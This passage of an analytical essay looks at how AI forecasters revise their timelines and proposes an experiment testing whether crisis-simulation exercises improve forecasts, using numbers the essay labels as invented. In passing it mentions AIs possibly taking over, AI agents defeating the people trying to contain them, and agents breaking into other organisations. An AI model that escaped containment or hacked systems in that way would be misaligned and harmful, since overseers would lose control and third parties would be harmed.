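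Other people also revised their forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicted that AIs might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many of these people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were progressing. Mowshowitz also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

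The criticism that people revised their judgement late is only partly fair. AI companies benefit when investors believe their models are improving quickly, so it was reasonable to discount what they said until an outsider had seen the data. But anyone who had already believed the companies shouldn't have been surprised by METR's report and had little reason to revise their judgement in November.

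*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports revisions in both directions within weeks. Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then became less comfortable with that position, partly because the companies' computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

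Tadepalli's other objection is that the report is about automating AI research, while sceptics mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts at everything. That step may require data from fields where AI can't easily practise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people both think the first step has a 40% chance of happening early enough in 2027, and METR's report raises this to 70%. One gives the second step a 60% chance of then following by the end of the year, so their overall estimate rises from 24% to 42%. The other gives it only 20%, so their estimate rises from 8% to 14%. Both have responded sensibly to the same report, but the gap between them has grown from 16 to 28 percentage points.

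### Argument

It is hard to tell how much an argument changes someone's mind by itself. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from 2027 to 2028. He mostly credited an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, based on benchmark scores and the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. But he added that the argument probably convinced him because events, such as disappointing returns from training ever larger models, had already shaped his intuitions.

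Lifland's forecasts show how the people around a forecaster can influence his judgement. In 2021 his median date for AGI was 2060, and he discounted earlier dates because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased towards them. His median was 2038 by early 2024 and moved to 2035 in the middle of that year, at least partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. He doesn't fully remember whether they gave him good arguments or he absorbed their opinion, which is a good reason for forecasters to record why they revise a forecast when they do it.

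Organised debates between people who disagree strongly have produced little agreement. At the end of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert still gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth. Expressed as odds, the worried group's median was still about 210 times the sceptics', down from about 330 times.

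In a smaller study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute looked for evidence that might change forecasters' minds where argument had not. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups then imagined a test in which AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Given that result, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so most of the gap disappeared.

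The experts' median estimate hardly changed, perhaps because many of them already expected such a result. With only eight experts, though, the median can also stay the same when individuals change their estimates. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating humans on day-long research tasks, because many forecasters already thought that would happen by 2027.

The same people disagreed far more about what faster AI progress would do to the world. METR asked how likely four extreme events were, such as global energy use doubling or halving in a year. Superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, while experts' was above 18%. Imagining that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast didn't close this gap. The experts generally took such acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, but some superforecasters didn't. Many superforecasters also thought physical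 limits and human intervention would prevent extreme effects.

This matches Tadepalli's complaint about November. Measurements of AI research can settle arguments about the research itself, but people who disagree about its consequences need evidence of a different kind. That might include how quickly companies outside the AI industry can use a capable model, or how often AI agents defeat the people trying to contain them.

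Even close colleagues may not come to agree on a forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model and see much the same data, but in April 2026 their median forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder were still two years apart. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's August update saw no reason to revise much if the forecasters couldn't convince each other. Another found it more useful to see them disagree. The second reader is probably right, because if colleagues always published the same date, outsiders couldn't tell how much the answer depends on judgement.

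### Taking part in an exercise

Adler titled his account of playing the AI *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Players in the China and Warsaw games also drew strong conclusions from playing.

These accounts are mostly about which risks matter and what to do about them, and much less about when AI will reach a given level. That is reassuring, because the pace of AI in an exercise is an assumption, not evidence about the real pace. But the accounts come from people who chose to write about their experience, and players whose views didn't change have less to write about. Players may also be wrong about how an exercise affected their beliefs, just as the programmers in METR's study misjudged their own experience.

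The lessons that Intelligence Rising's facilitators listed have a similar weakness. Without a record of what the facilitators believed at the start, nobody can tell which lessons were new to them. The AI Futures Project has such a record for Kokotajlo and Lifland, and it doesn't mention exercises. Exercises may still have influenced them, since Lifland has forgotten some of his reasons. But if exercises had strongly affected when either of them expected AGI, they would probably have mentioned it.

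Some organisers already collect part of what a before-and-after comparison would need. RAND's exercise ends with a look back at the players' first recommendations, which could show how a session changes the policies people favour. Sentient Futures collects feedback only after the session, so it can learn whether players feel they have changed their minds, but not whether their views have become more accurate.

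### A test of whether playing improves judgement

An organiser could run a fairly simple experiment to compare how playing an exercise and reading its scenario affect people's forecasts. Everyone who signs up first gives the probability that each of a set of events will happen within six months. The organiser then randomly assigns half to play and half to spend the same time reading the scenario. Both groups give their probabilities again that evening, and the organiser scores all the forecasts after six months.

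The group that only reads the scenario matters because reading alone can change people's minds. Lifland told AXRP that it is valuable to work out a future in detail and offer specific hypotheses, and readers get those hypotheses too. If readers and players change their minds equally, playing adds nothing to reading, at least for forecasting. Randomising people after they sign up also spreads unusually worried volunteers across both groups.

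Here is how the results might look with four questions. All the numbers are invented, and both groups start with the same average forecasts:

| Event within six months | Before | Readers after | Players after | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI doubles the record time horizon | 40% | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| An AI company reports that its agents broke into another organisation | 50% | 60% | 80% | Yes |
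| The US and China agree to limit AI training | 20% | 30% | 50% | No |
| A government takes control of an AI company | 30% | 40% | 60% | No |
| Average Brier score | 0.185 | 0.165 | 0.185 | |

The players raised every forecast by 30 percentage points, but their overall accuracy didn't change because they gained as much on the two events that happened as they lost on the two that didn't. The readers changed their forecasts by only a third as much but became slightly more accurate. A feedback form would have made the exercise look successful, because nearly all the players could truthfully have said that it changed their view of AI.

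The result follows from a simple formula. If someone raises every probability by the same amount *d*, the average Brier score changes by

*d*<sup>2</sup> + 2*d* × (average forecast − share of events that happened)

The average forecast was 35%, and half of the events happened. The players raised their forecasts by 30 points (*d* = 0.3), so their score changed by 0.09 + 0.6 × (0.35 − 0.5) = 0. A rise of 15 points would have improved the score the most, and a rise of more than 30 would have made it worse. So even if people underestimate how fast AI will change the world, as Todd found most forecasters had, an exercise can move their forecasts too far in the right direction.

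The real experiment would need many more questions. Everyone forecasts the same events, so adding participants doesn't help if those events turn out unusually. With 40 unrelated questions like these, the standard error of the change in the players' score would still be about 0.04, twice the readers' improvement. Questions about AI are rarely unrelated, because one surprisingly good model can settle several of them at once. An organiser would therefore have to repeat the experiment over a year or two, with new questions and new groups of players.

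Organisers should score questions about what AI can do separately from questions about how governments, companies and the public react. A large change in players' forecasts of AI capability would be a warning sign. If players improved only on the questions about reactions, organisers could tell them to keep what they had learned about governments and ignore the scenario's dates.

Participants should also answer again a month later, before the outcomes are known. Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation with an AI wore off within months, and the effect of an exercise might too. If participants' forecasts had returned to their starting point, the organiser would know that the answers they gave that evening mostly reflected the excitement of the game.
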